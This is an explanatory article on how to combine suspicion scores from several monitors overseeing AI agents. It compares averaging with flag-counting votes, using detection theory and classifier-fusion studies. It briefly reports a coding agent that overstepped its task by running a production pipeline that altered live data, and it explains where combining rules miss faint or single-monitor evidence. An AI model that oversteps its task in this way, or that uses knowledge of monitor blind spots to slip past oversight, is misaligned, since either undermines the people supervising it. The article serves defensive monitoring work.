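# Averaging suspicion scores or counting flags when several monitors watch an AI agent

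## What is being combined when several monitors check the same action?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can run commands, edit files and send messages. Companies let agents work for long stretches without a person checking every step, and some of what an agent does may be harmful, by mistake or on purpose. A common precaution is to have other programs, called monitors, read what the agent does and rate how suspicious it looks. Monitors rating the same action will sometimes disagree, so somebody has to choose a rule for turning their ratings into one decision. The rule can average the ratings, or it can turn each rating into a yes or a no and count the yeses. The two methods can pick out different actions from the same ratings.

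The watched model is the agent under observation. A monitor reads its actions and returns a rating. It can be another language model, a small trained classifier, or a fixed rule, such as one that flags any command that deletes a directory. For language-model monitors, *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as a model together with its prompt, so the same model with two different prompts counts as two monitors. An "action" may be a single command or a whole trajectory, which is the record of a session from the first request to the last output. In much of the research, monitors rate whole trajectories.

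After the monitors rate an action, the system can let it pass, stop it, or send it to an audit, where a person or a more expensive model examines it closely. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the same division, with detection triggering either automated safeguards or human review. To stop an action, the system must decide before the action takes effect. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes auto mode, the monitoring system for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as deciding whether the agent's next action goes ahead. Other monitors read finished sessions in batches, so their ratings can only help decide which sessions to audit.

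AI labs already use several monitors to watch their own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that such monitors have become the main form of oversight for agents that developers use in-house, and that many of these monitors run on the developer's own unreleased models.

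*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) notes that a lone monitor is a single point of failure, although no panel selected in that study beat the best single monitor on new data. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (Apollo Research, 2026) includes an example of how badly one monitor can fail. The study had 16 language models rate coding sessions from 1 to 10 for severity. In one session, the agent was supposed to fix a bug and write tests, but it also ran the full production pipeline, which made hard-to-reverse changes to live data and cost money. The reference rating, from a more elaborate grading process with access to the details of the failure, was 8. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but gave it a 2, reasoning that the fix was correct and the pipeline had finished without errors. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 gave it a 5, Google's Gemini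 3.1 Pro a 6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 a 7. A company that relied on Sonnet 4.6 alone would probably have let the session through. A company with all seven ratings would have had to decide how to combine them.

### Scores, flags and thresholds

A suspicion score is a number that rises with how likely or how serious a harmful action appears to be. Monitors differ in which of the two they report. Apollo Research's scale runs from "no issue" to catastrophic and irreversible harm to an organisation, so it measures seriousness. The monitors that Storf and colleagues built write out their reasoning and then give a whole number from 1 to 10 for the degree of suspicion. Where a monitor refused or returned no usable number, the researchers entered a 5. This default pulls an average towards the middle of the scale, and in a vote with a cut-off of 6 it counts as a "no", even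 though the monitor gave no usable score.

A flag is a yes-or-no verdict, usually made by comparing a monitor's score with that monitor's own cut-off, called a local threshold. Apollo Research gives the example of treating every score of 7 or more as a detection. Some monitors return only the verdict, so the user cannot change the cut-off set by the monitor's builder. In either case, the flag doesn't record how far the score was from the cut-off, so a 7 and a 10 produce the same flag.

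An averaging rule also needs a cut-off, but applies it after combining the monitors' scores. This cut-off, the pooled threshold, is the value the combined score must reach to trigger a response. The two methods differ mainly in this order. Voting first applies a cut-off to each monitor's score, then counts the resulting flags.

### Catches, false alarms and rare harm

Two rates describe how well any of these rules performs. The catch rate (or true positive rate) is the share of harmful actions that the rule picks out, and the false-alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of harmless actions that it picks out. Neither rate means much without the other, because lowering a threshold can raise both but cannot reduce either. For example, a rule that picks out every action has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

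A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the usual way to show the trade-off between catching harmful actions and raising false alarms. It plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Guesswork gives a diagonal line, because it flags the same share of harmful and harmless actions. A good monitor's curve climbs steeply at the left edge, where false alarms are few. People who run monitors care mostly about this region, and Storf and colleagues measured only the area under the curve up to a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, scaled so that a perfect monitor gets 1.0 and guesswork gets 0.1. The best monitors from their simplest search, over combinations of models and prompts, reached 0.85 and 0.87.

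False alarms get this attention because the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, can be very low. Suppose that 100 actions in a million are harmful, and that a rule has a catch rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The rule flags 90 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99 in 100 of its alarms are false. These numbers are invented, but their scale is plausible. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (March 2026) reported on a system that had reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the top level. That is at most one moderate alert for every 10,000 sessions. Alerts are not a count of harmful actions, since some are false and some harm goes unnoticed, but a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would have produced at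 least a hundred times as many.

The audit budget is the number of actions that people or costly models can examine closely in a given period, and it is small next to the number of actions that monitors can score. Scoring a session with one of the models that Apollo Research recommends cost between 4 and 42 US cents, and using Apollo's strongest three-model combination cost 89 cents. By contrast, Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent roughly $400,000 in API credits analyzing one incident, which involved about 1,300 agent transcripts and a large body of related files.

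### The rules, and three actions that divide them

Suppose n monitors give an action the scores s₁ to sₙ. The averaging rule triggers if (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n is at least the pooled threshold. A monitor flags the action if its score reaches its local threshold, and the k-of-n rule triggers if at least k monitors flag the action. Setting k to 1 gives the any-flag rule. Setting k to the smallest whole number above n/2 gives the majority rule, which requires two flags when there are three monitors.

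In this example, three monitors each score an action from 0 to 10. Each monitor has a local threshold of 6, and the pooled threshold is 5. A score equal to a threshold reaches it.

| Action | Scores | Mean | Flags | Averaging | Majority | Any-flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 4, 4 | 5.67 | 1 | picked | passed | picked |
| B | 6, 6, 2 | 4.67 | 2 | passed | picked | picked |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 0 | picked | passed | passed |

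Averaging picks A and C, the majority rule picks only B, and the any-flag rule picks A and B. No action satisfies all three.

The averaging rule treats the total amount of suspicion as the evidence, and a point counts the same whichever monitor gives it. The 9 on action A therefore makes up for the two 4s. If the first monitor had given A a 6, the mean would have been 4.67 and the action would have passed. Action C is caught because its three middling scores add up to enough suspicion, even though none of them would raise a flag individually.

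The majority rule counts only how many monitors' scores cross the threshold. The 9 on action A counts as one vote, just as a 6 would, and the 2 on action B counts as no vote, just as a 0 or a 5 would. Averaging lets B through because the 2, a strong impression of innocence, lowers the mean more than a near miss would. Under the any-flag rule, one score over the threshold is enough to flag the action, however low the other two are.

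When all the monitors share one local threshold, the any-flag rule is equivalent to comparing the highest score with that threshold, and a majority of three is equivalent to comparing the middle score with it. So each rule, including averaging, reduces three scores to a single number and applies a cut-off to it. The rules differ in whether that number is the mean, the highest or the middle score.

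The rules in the table disagree for two reasons. The first is where the thresholds are set. If the local threshold drops from 6 to 5, the majority rule picks B and C, and the any-flag rule picks all three. If the pooled threshold rises to 5.5, averaging picks only A. The second is that the rules rank the actions differently. Averaging ranks them by mean score (A, C, B), the majority rule by middle score (B, C, A), and the any-flag rule by highest score (A, B, C). Changing the thresholds can't remove this difference, because a threshold only determines how far down its ranking a rule picks actions.

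The scores alone don't show which order is right, because the example doesn't specify which of the actions is harmful. The first monitor may have given A a 9 because it alone could recognise a dangerous command, or because it tends to score too high. Three 5s may be three faint signs of real trouble, or the monitors may be using the middle of the scale to mean "unsure". The session in which the agent ran the production pipeline has the same ambiguity. With a cut-off of 7, three of the seven models flag it, so the any-flag rule picks it and the majority rule does not. Its mean score is 5.57, so whether an averaging rule picks it depends on the pooled threshold. This session has a reference rating, which favours picking it, but one session is not enough evidence for choosing a rule.

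### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Choosing a rule requires many actions whose true status is known, and carefully chosen thresholds. Comparing the rules by how much harm they catch is misleading if every monitor stays at its usual threshold. The any-flag rule always catches at least as much as the majority rule, because it flags every action the majority rule flags and others too.

If three monitors each raise false alarms on 5 per cent of harmless actions, and we assume for now that their errors are independent, the any-flag rule has an overall false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3 per cent. The majority rule needs two false flags on the same action, which happens about 0.7 per cent of the time. The any-flag rule therefore produces some twenty times as many false alarms from the same flags, so a higher catch rate would be weak evidence that it is better. To bring both rules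 to 5 per cent overall, each monitor's own false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.7 per cent under the any-flag rule and could rise to about 13.5 per cent under the majority rule. A fair test therefore sets a stricter threshold for each monitor under the any-flag rule than under the majority rule.

Evaluators already fix the false alarm rate of single monitors in advance. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), monitors score each run from 0 to 1, and the researchers set the threshold for a flag so that 5 per cent of innocent runs exceed it. With several monitors, the rate to fix is the share of innocent runs flagged by the whole rule, after the averaging or counting. Averaging and voting may not reach exactly the same rate when scores are coarse. Three monitors that give whole numbers from 0 to 10 can produce 31 different means but only 11 different middle scores,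 so a majority vote with one shared threshold has fewer possible settings and may only come close to the target rate.

A fair comparison of two combining rules uses the same monitors, the same actions and the same overall false-alarm rate. If the monitors differ, a difference in results may come from their quality rather than from the rules. The actions must match because the catch rate and false-alarm rate both depend on how subtle the harmful actions are and how odd the harmless ones look. Under these conditions, the rule with the higher catch rate is better at that false-alarm rate. The other rule may be better at a different false-alarm rate, since two ROC curves can cross.

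## How much information is lost when a score becomes a flag?

When all monitors use the same threshold, at least k of n monitors flag an action exactly when the k-th highest score reaches that threshold, so the result of the vote depends only on that score. With an odd number of monitors, a majority vote therefore checks whether the median score reaches the threshold.

Voting can be worse than averaging in two ways. The k-th highest score may summarize the evidence less well than the mean, and a company without the scores has less room to adjust its rule. It can't recompute a majority vote at a different local threshold, as it could with the scores, so it can change only k, which has three possible values when there are three monitors.

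To put a number on the first cost, we need to know the best that any rule could do with the scores.

### The best use of the scores

The likelihood ratio of a set of scores is how many times likelier those scores are on a harmful action than on a harmless one. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that if a rule picks every action whose likelihood ratio exceeds some cut-off, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate has a higher catch rate. This result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, holds because each set of scores a rule picks adds something to the catch rate and something to the false-alarm rate, and the likelihood ratio is the first amount divided by the second. A company that can tolerate false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless actions therefore catches the most harmful ones by picking the actions with the highest ratios first, until it reaches that limit.

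Now suppose that the monitors are independent. Here this means that once we know whether an action is harmful, one monitor's score gives no further information about another's. (Real monitors often make the same mistakes, and the formula then needs extra terms.) The probability of a whole set of scores is the product of the separate probabilities, so the likelihood ratios (LR) multiply and their logarithms add:

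log LR(s₁, …, sₙ) = log LR₁(s₁) + … + log LRₙ(sₙ)

The best rule for independent monitors adds up these log-likelihood ratios and compares the total with a pooled threshold. *Distributed Detection in Ad Hoc Networks Through Quantized Consensus* (Zhu and Chen, 2016) starts from the same fact, that an optimal decision needs only the average log-likelihood ratio when the sensors are identical and independent.

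An averaging rule adds up raw scores instead, so it is optimal only if raw scores and log-likelihood ratios put actions in the same order. Suppose that monitor i's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same standard deviation σᵢ on harmful and harmless actions, and that their mean is higher by dᵢ on the harmful ones. The monitor's log-likelihood ratio is then

(dᵢ / σᵢ²) × (sᵢ − mᵢ)

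where mᵢ is the midpoint between the two means. This is a straight line in the score. If all the monitors have the same d and the same σ, they all have the same multiplier, and ranking actions by the total gives the same order as ranking them by the mean score. Under these conditions (normal scores, equal spread, equal skill) a plain average is the best possible rule.

If the monitors differ in skill, the best rule is a weighted average. Suppose the scores from all three have a standard deviation of 1, but the gap d is 2 for one monitor and 1 for the other two. The best weights are then 2, 1 and 1. At an overall false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the weighted average catches 55 per cent of harmful actions. A plain average still catches 49 per cent, while the strongest monitor alone catches only 37 per cent.

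If scores vary more on harmful actions than on harmless ones, no weighted average of them is the best rule. Suppose harmless scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The log-likelihood ratio then contains a term in s², so it rises increasingly fast as the score rises. The scores 3, 0, 0 and the scores 1, 1, 1 have the same mean, but the first set is about five times as likely on a harmful action as on a harmless one, and the second is about half as likely. The any-flag rule can separate these two actions, which averaging treats as identical. The problem is worse when only one monitor can recognise a particular kind of harm.

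### The best use of the flags

The same lemma applies if all we have is flags. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out the best rule for independent detectors that each give a yes or a no. It is a weighted vote. (Chow had already shown that a weighted majority is optimal for independent pattern recognisers, as *Measurement-based statistical fusion methods for distributed sensor networks* notes.) If monitor i has a local catch rate cᵢ and a local false-alarm rate fᵢ, it contributes

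- log(cᵢ / fᵢ) when it flags the action, and
- log((1 − cᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ)) when it doesn't.

For any useful monitor, a flag contributes a positive amount and silence contributes a negative amount. The difference between them is the monitor's voting weight, which equals the logarithm of the odds ratio cᵢ(1 − fᵢ) / (fᵢ(1 − cᵢ)). Zeng, Ren and Wu (2021), in *Low-complexity Distributed Detection with One-bit Memory Under Neyman-Pearson Criterion*, use this ratio to measure how well a detector separates the two cases. The detector's flags carry no information if the ratio is 1, and if it is below 1 they point the wrong way and can be reversed.

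Suppose that one strong monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful actions with false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless ones, and that two weak monitors each catch 40 per cent with false alarms on 10 per cent. If only the strong monitor flags an action, the likelihood ratio is 90 × (0.6/0.9)², or 40. If only the two weak ones flag it, the ratio is (0.1/0.99) × 4², or about 1.6. A majority rule would flag only the second action, even though the evidence of harm is much stronger for the first.

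When all the monitors have the same two rates, their weights are equal and the weighted vote becomes a count, the k-of-n rule. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how sensor networks combine reports, treats equal voting in any other situation as a choice made for simplicity. That choice has some merit, because the weighted vote requires good estimates of every monitor's catch rate, and harmful actions are rare, so there may be few examples to estimate from.

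Chair and Varshney's original rule minimizes the total number of errors, so it includes the logarithm of the prior odds that an action is harmful. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016), which applies the rule to sepsis in newborn babies, writes this term out. Minimizing total errors makes little sense when harm is rare. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the term is −9.2 (in natural logarithms), while flags from all three monitors in the example above contribute only +7.3. The rule would never pick any action, because passing them all produces just one error in 10,000. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, instead used the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which maximizes detections at a fixed overall false-alarm rate. This changes the threshold but not the weights.

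Abdelkader and colleagues stress that even the best weights make the result optimal only for the information the flags retain. A decision based on the scores themselves may be much better.

### Three monitors at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent

Suppose we have three independent monitors. Each gives harmless actions scores with mean 0 and harmful actions scores with mean 1, and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The two distributions overlap heavily, so the monitors are mediocre. We want an overall false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

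A single monitor needs a threshold of 2.33, because one per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. That threshold is 1.33 standard deviations above the mean of the harmful scores, so the monitor catches about 9.2 per cent of the harm.

For the rules that count flags, p is each monitor's local false-alarm rate, and the second column of the table gives the rule's overall false-alarm rate in terms of p. Setting the overall rate to 1 per cent and solving for p determines the local threshold. The threshold minus 1 is its distance above the harmful mean, which determines each monitor's local catch rate. Substituting that catch rate for p in the formula gives the catch rate of the whole rule.

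| Rule | Overall false-alarm rate | Local false-alarm rate p | Local threshold | Local catch rate | Catch rate of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | p | 1.00% | 2.33 | 9.2% | 9% |
| Any-flag | 1 − (1 − p)³ | 0.33% | 2.71 | 4.3% | 12% |
| Majority (2 of 3) | 3p² − 2p³ | 5.89% | 1.56 | 28.6% | 20% |
| All three | p³ | 21.5% | 0.79 | 58.4% | 20% |

The average of three independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or 0.577, so the threshold for the average is 2.33 × 0.577, or 1.34. Average scores for harmful actions are centred on 1. The threshold is 0.34 above that centre, or 0.59 of the average's standard deviation, and about 28 per cent of harmful actions score above it.

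With the same monitors and the same number of false alarms, averaging catches 28 per cent, the majority rule 20 per cent and any-flag 12 per cent. By the lemma, no other rule could beat averaging on these scores. Averaging only two of the monitors would catch 18 per cent, so using the third adds only 2 percentage points if the company takes a majority vote instead of averaging.

Individual actions show where the difference comes from. With these distributions, the log-likelihood ratio of an action is the sum of its scores minus 1.5. Three scores of 1.5 give a ratio of 3, which means they are about 20 times likelier on a harmful action than on a harmless one. The majority rule doesn't flag this action, because each score is just below the 1.56 threshold. It does flag an action with scores of 1.6, 1.6 and −1, which are only about twice as likely on a harmful action. At a fixed false-alarm rate,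 flagging actions on such weak evidence leaves less room to flag those with stronger evidence.

The table also makes voting look better in one respect, because it assumes the company can choose each rule's local threshold freely. If the monitors' thresholds were fixed at a local false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the majority rule would have the overall false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent worked out earlier and would catch about 17 per cent of harmful actions. The any-flag rule would go far over the limit, so the company could use the remaining 0.3 percentage points only by picking some single-flag actions at random.

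### Large panels and the factor of 1.57

With many monitors and a faint signal, the loss from voting approaches a fixed ratio. Suppose n independent monitors have the same bell curves as before, except that the harmful mean is higher by only a small amount δ. The average of their n scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the harmful and harmless averages are centred δ√n standard deviations apart.

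With the vote's local threshold at 0, each monitor flags half of the harmless actions. The height of the bell curve at its centre is 1/√(2π), or 0.399, so the chance of a flag rises from 0.5 to about 0.5 + 0.399δ on a harmful action. The share of monitors that flag an action has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. Dividing the rise by this gives a separation of 0.798δ√n, about four-fifths of what averaging achieves. Separation grows with the square root of the number of monitors, so a vote needs exactly π/2, or about 1.57, times as many monitors to match averaging, which means 157 monitors voting do about as well as an average over 100.

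Engineers call this loss the 2-decibel penalty for one-bit detection. The penalty depends on the type of noise, and *One-Bit Coherent Distributed Radar Detection in Clutter via Velocity-Plane Search* (2026) identifies a radar setting, dominated by unwanted echoes, where it can disappear.

The factor of 1.57 also assumes that each monitor flags half of all harmless actions, a threshold few people would choose. With a panel of 100 such monitors, the company would require about 62 flags before acting, and the overall false-alarm rate would be about 1 per cent. The loss grows quickly if each monitor has a more cautious threshold. The factor rises to about 4.5 when each monitor's false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, and to about 14 when it is 1 per cent. *Line Spectrum Estimation and Detection with Few-bit ADCs* (2023), a paper on detecting signals with coarse digital converters, finds the same pattern.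 For weak signals, the loss is about π/2 with the threshold at zero, and it rises rapidly as the threshold moves away from the centre of the noise. Counting flags from a large panel of monitors tuned for use on their own can therefore discard most of the information in their scores about faint signs of harm.

The three monitors in the table above also share a single local threshold. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, proved that with two possible answers and identical, independent sensors, using different thresholds has no asymptotic benefit as the number of sensors grows. With only a few sensors, different thresholds can help, even when the sensors are identical.

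A vote can need fewer monitors than an average if the scores aren't normal. Suppose they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Tarighati and Jaldén (2015), in *Optimality of Rate Balancing in Wireless Sensor Networks*, name it as a common model in this field alongside the normal distribution. Under this distribution, extreme scores are fairly frequent on harmless actions too, so a very high score is no stronger evidence than a moderately high one. The log-likelihood ratio is flat except between the two means, and when the signal is faint, nearly every score falls on a flat part. A flag then keeps almost all the useful information, while extreme scores make the average noisier. In this case, a large vote needs only half as many monitors as an average. The advantage of averaging in the worked example therefore comes partly from assuming normal scores, and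 anyone relying on it should check how their monitors' scores are distributed.

### When one bit per monitor is enough

Much of this theory comes from distributed detection, the study of how separate sensors can report to a central computer when they can send only limited data. A flag takes one bit, and a detailed score takes several. In *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications*, Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007) ask how to divide a fixed total of bits among sensors. They compare designs by Chernoff information, which measures how fast the chance of a wrong decision shrinks as independent observations accumulate. If the best one-bit message keeps at least half the Chernoff information of the full observation, the best design uses one sensor per available bit, with each sending a single flag.

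Known signals in normal noise meet this condition. When the signal is faint, a flag keeps 2/π, or 64 per cent, of the information in a full score, so flags from two sensors carry more information than a full score from one. If the sensors can send only 30 bits in total, 30 one-bit flags would carry about as much information as 19 full scores, while three-bit scores from 10 sensors could never carry more than 10 full scores would.

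Tarighati and Jaldén point out that this argument assumes more sensors are available. If the number of sensors is limited and each could send more bits, sending only flags is generally no longer optimal, because more detailed messages from the existing sensors would improve the decision. Monitoring an AI agent is much closer to this second case. Each additional monitor requires running another model on every action, while sending a number instead of a yes or no takes practically no extra resources. The theorem is a good argument for adding independent monitors, but not for throwing away the scores of the monitors one already has.

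The loss depends on the stage at which scores become flags. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win (2008), in *Data Fusion Trees for Detection*, study networks in which groups of sensors report to intermediate nodes, each of which passes on one bit. In one example, two large groups each reach a verdict using half of the permitted false-alarm rate, and the centre raises an alarm if either group does, which is the any-flag rule applied to groups. As the groups grow, the chance of missing the event shrinks at the same exponential rate as if every sensor had reported directly to the centre. The result concerns only that rate, and it does not hold if the aim is to minimise total errors. Still, it suggests that a yes or no from a large, well-pooled group loses much less information than a yes or no from each member. Zhu and Chen reach a related conclusion for sensors that exchange one-bit messages with their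 neighbours over many rounds. Errors usually decline more slowly with a single round of flags than with full scores, but repeated rounds can recover the average log-likelihood ratio closely enough to match the rate for full scores.

One extra bit per sensor can also make flags almost as accurate as raw readings. Thomopoulos and colleagues modelled four independent sensors with normal noise, each with a catch rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. With only flags, and two required to raise an alarm, the system had a catch rate of 99.95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1.4 per cent. Adding up the raw readings gave 99.98 per cent and 0.1 per cent. When each sensor sent one more bit to show whether its reading was close to the threshold or clearly on one side, the catch rate was 99.98 per cent and the false-alarm rate was 0.13 per cent.

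With both methods at a false-alarm rate of 1.4 per cent, counting flags misses about 480 harmful events in a million, and summing the readings misses about 6. This difference is hard to see in the example's catch rates, which all look similar. Flags still lose information when the sensors are strong, and the loss is unimportant only if a few hundred misses in a million are acceptable.

For faint signals in normal noise, four well-placed score levels reduce the factor of 1.57 to about 1.13, and eight reduce it to about 1.04. *Multi-bit Distributed Detection of Sparse Stochastic Signals over Error-Prone Reporting Channels* (2024) also finds that the number of sensors needed to match full-precision readings falls gradually as each message gets more bits. A monitor that rates actions in whole numbers from 1 to 10, as Storf and colleagues' monitors do, therefore loses very little information to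 rounding if it uses the whole scale. If it gives nearly every action a 1 or a 2, its scores may carry hardly more information than a flag.

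## Do averages beat votes in practice, and when do they lose?

Unlike the three normal monitors in the worked example, real classifiers have score distributions that nobody knows in advance, and their probability estimates are often wrong. Researchers in pattern recognition have compared combining rules on real classifiers since the 1990s, mostly for reading handwriting and recognising people. In their experiments, averages usually do slightly better than votes. But averages do worse under some well-understood conditions, sometimes by a lot.

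### Faces, voices and handwritten digits

*On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998) compared several rules on two tasks. In the first, a person claimed an identity and the system had to accept or reject the claim. One classifier scored a frontal photograph, another a profile, and a third the voice. The researchers measured each method's equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine people rejected equals the share of impostors accepted.

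| Method | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Frontal face alone | 12.2% |
| Profile alone | 8.5% |
| Voice alone | 1.4% |
| Mean of the three scores | 0.7% |
| Median | 1.2% |
| Product | 1.4% |
| Minimum | 4.5% |
| Maximum | 12.2% |

The mean halved the error rate of the best single classifier. Kittler and colleagues didn't include a majority vote in this test, but the median of three scores can stand in for one. The mean beat the median, but this is weak evidence that averages beat votes, because the data came from only 37 people. With 37 genuine attempts, one wrongly rejected person changes the rejection rate by 2.7 percentage points, several times the gap between the two rules.

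The second task was to read handwritten digits from envelopes. The researchers trained four different classifiers on 18,468 images and tested them on another 2,213. The best single classifier got 94.8 per cent right (about 116 mistakes). The median got 98.19 per cent (40 mistakes), the mean 98.05 per cent (43) and a majority vote 97.96 per cent (45). Combining the classifiers helped a great deal, but whether the researchers averaged or voted made almost no difference.

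The maximum did much worse, at 93.93 per cent, exactly the accuracy of one of the four classifiers, which modelled each digit with a normal distribution. For 20 of the digits, Kittler and colleagues list the probability that each classifier assigned to the correct answer, and this classifier's figure is 1.00 on 16 of them. A classifier that is so often certain will nearly always supply the maximum, so the rule probably just followed it. The same thing may have happened in the identity test, where the maximum had the same error rate as the frontal face classifier. An any-flag rule with one shared threshold has this weakness too, since a monitor that usually gives high scores will raise most of the flags.

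### Why averaging tolerates wrong probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities identified only 84.7 per cent of the digits correctly, fewer than the weakest classifier alone. This is a problem for the theory, because multiplying is equivalent to adding log-likelihood ratios, which is the best rule if the classifiers are independent, their probabilities are correct and every digit is equally common. Kittler and colleagues derived the average as a rough approximation to the product, valid only if each classifier's evidence barely changes the initial probabilities, which they concede is unrealistic in most applications.

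Their explanation for the average's success is that it is less sensitive to errors. Suppose that the correct probability of a class, given what classifier i observes, is Pᵢ, and that the classifier reports Pᵢ + eᵢ. For small errors, the mistake multiplies the product by about

1 + e₁/P₁ + … + eₙ/Pₙ

and multiplies the sum by

1 + (e₁ + … + eₙ) / (P₁ + … + Pₙ).

In the product, each error is divided by the probability it affects, which is below 1, so the error grows, especially when the probability is small. In the sum, the errors are divided by the total of the probabilities, which is usually above 1 for the likeliest class, so they shrink.

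For example, suppose three classifiers should output probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, but the third outputs 0.05. The product falls by half, from 0.064 to 0.032, while the sum falls by only 3 per cent, from 1.70 to 1.65. If the third classifier outputs zero, as happened with some of the digits, the product is zero regardless of the other two.

This is a good argument for averaging probabilities instead of multiplying them, but it doesn't show that averaging is better than voting. Voting also tolerates wrong probabilities, because a small error changes a vote only if it moves a score across the threshold.

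### Means against medians

*Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, a 1999 book chapter by Tumer and Ghosh, compares the mean with the median, maximum and minimum. It doesn't test votes on yes-or-no labels, but with two classes and an odd number of classifiers, the median can again stand in for a majority vote.

Their analysis starts from the boundary at which a classifier switches from one class to another. Noise in the classifier's probabilities shifts this boundary slightly, which adds errors to those that even a perfect classifier would make. The expected number of added errors is proportional to the variance of the boundary's position. If the classifiers are unbiased and their errors are independent, averaging the probabilities from n of them divides the added error by n. The other rules reduce it by less. The table gives the fraction of a single classifier's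 added error that remains when the noise is normally distributed.

| Classifiers | Mean | Median | Maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.449 | 0.560 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.210 | 0.392 |
| 15 | 0.067 | 0.102 | 0.301 |

With 15 classifiers, the median leaves 1.53 times as much added error as the mean. This ratio approaches 1.57 as the number of classifiers grows. The same factor separates large votes from large averages when the signals are faint and normally distributed.

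The differences in Tumer and Ghosh's experiments were smaller, partly because these factors apply only to the added error, and partly because networks trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes. They trained two kinds of neural network on six public data sets, with tasks ranging from diagnosing breast cancer to identifying diseased soybeans, and combined three, five or seven networks at a time. On a data set of DNA sequences, a single network of the better kind had an error rate of 13.5 per cent. Taking the mean of seven such networks' outputs lowered the rate to 12.1 per cent, compared with 12.3 for the median and 12.6 for the maximum.

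Across the six data sets, whether the mean or the median did better depended on whether the panel mixed two kinds of network. Of the 36 panels made up of one kind, the mean had the lower error rate in 24 and the median in 7, with 5 ties. Of the 18 mixed panels, the median did better in 13 and the mean in 3. Most of the gaps are below one percentage point. Panels of different sizes share the same data, so these aren't 54 independent tests. The largest gap came from a mixed panel of seven networks classifying glass splinters, where the mean had an error rate of 32.5 per cent and the median 27.9 per cent, but that data set has only 214 samples.

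The median may have done better on mixed panels for two reasons. If one kind of network gives more extreme outputs, it has more influence on the mean than on the median. Tumer and Ghosh also describe giving the better kind of network the extra place on an odd-sized panel, so it could outvote the weaker kind.

The mean did better than the median on a seventh data set, of underwater sonar signals, where the networks had different evidence. The researchers extracted two separate sets of measurements from each signal. With three networks of one kind, some using each set, the mean had an error rate of 3.7 per cent and the median 5.8 per cent. The median of three outputs keeps one and ignores how high or low the other two are, which wastes information when the networks use different measurements. The mean therefore has an advantage when monitors have different evidence, and the median when they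 have different scoring habits.

### Fingerprints and faces at one false match in 10,000

Most of these experiments measure total errors, or errors at a threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common. People who monitor AI agents need results at very low false-alarm rates, which require far more data. *Studies of Biometric Fusion* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2006), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had enough data. It used police fingerprints and photographs of about 187,000 people, scored by three fingerprint programs and three face-recognition programs, and compared eight combining rules at a fixed rate of one false match per 10,000 impostors. A match here corresponds to a flag, and a false match to a false alarm.

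The most accurate rule estimated a likelihood ratio from each score and multiplied the ratios, a method that follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma when the scores are independent. The product did badly on the handwritten digits, but it did well here because Ulery and colleagues carefully fitted the distributions of genuine and impostor scores to tens of thousands of examples of each. A weighted sum, with weights chosen to give the fewest misses at the target rate, was nearly as accurate.

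Summing the raw scores was one of the worst rules, except when combining two fingers scored by the same program. One of the better rules was a kind of vote, in which the system sets each program's threshold to give the same false-match rate and accepts a person if any program reports a match. In a companion paper, *Evaluation of Selected Biometric Fusion Techniques*, Ulery, Fellner and colleagues (2006) call the belief that combining decisions is ineffective an "oft-repeated canard", though they also conclude that combining scores works better.

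The main NIST report describes this rule as accepting a person if either program does, but the companion NIST paper describes it as requiring both programs to accept. The main report's description fits the results better. Ulery and colleagues found that combining helps mainly because one program recognises genuine people whom the other misses, and requiring both programs to accept would reject those people.

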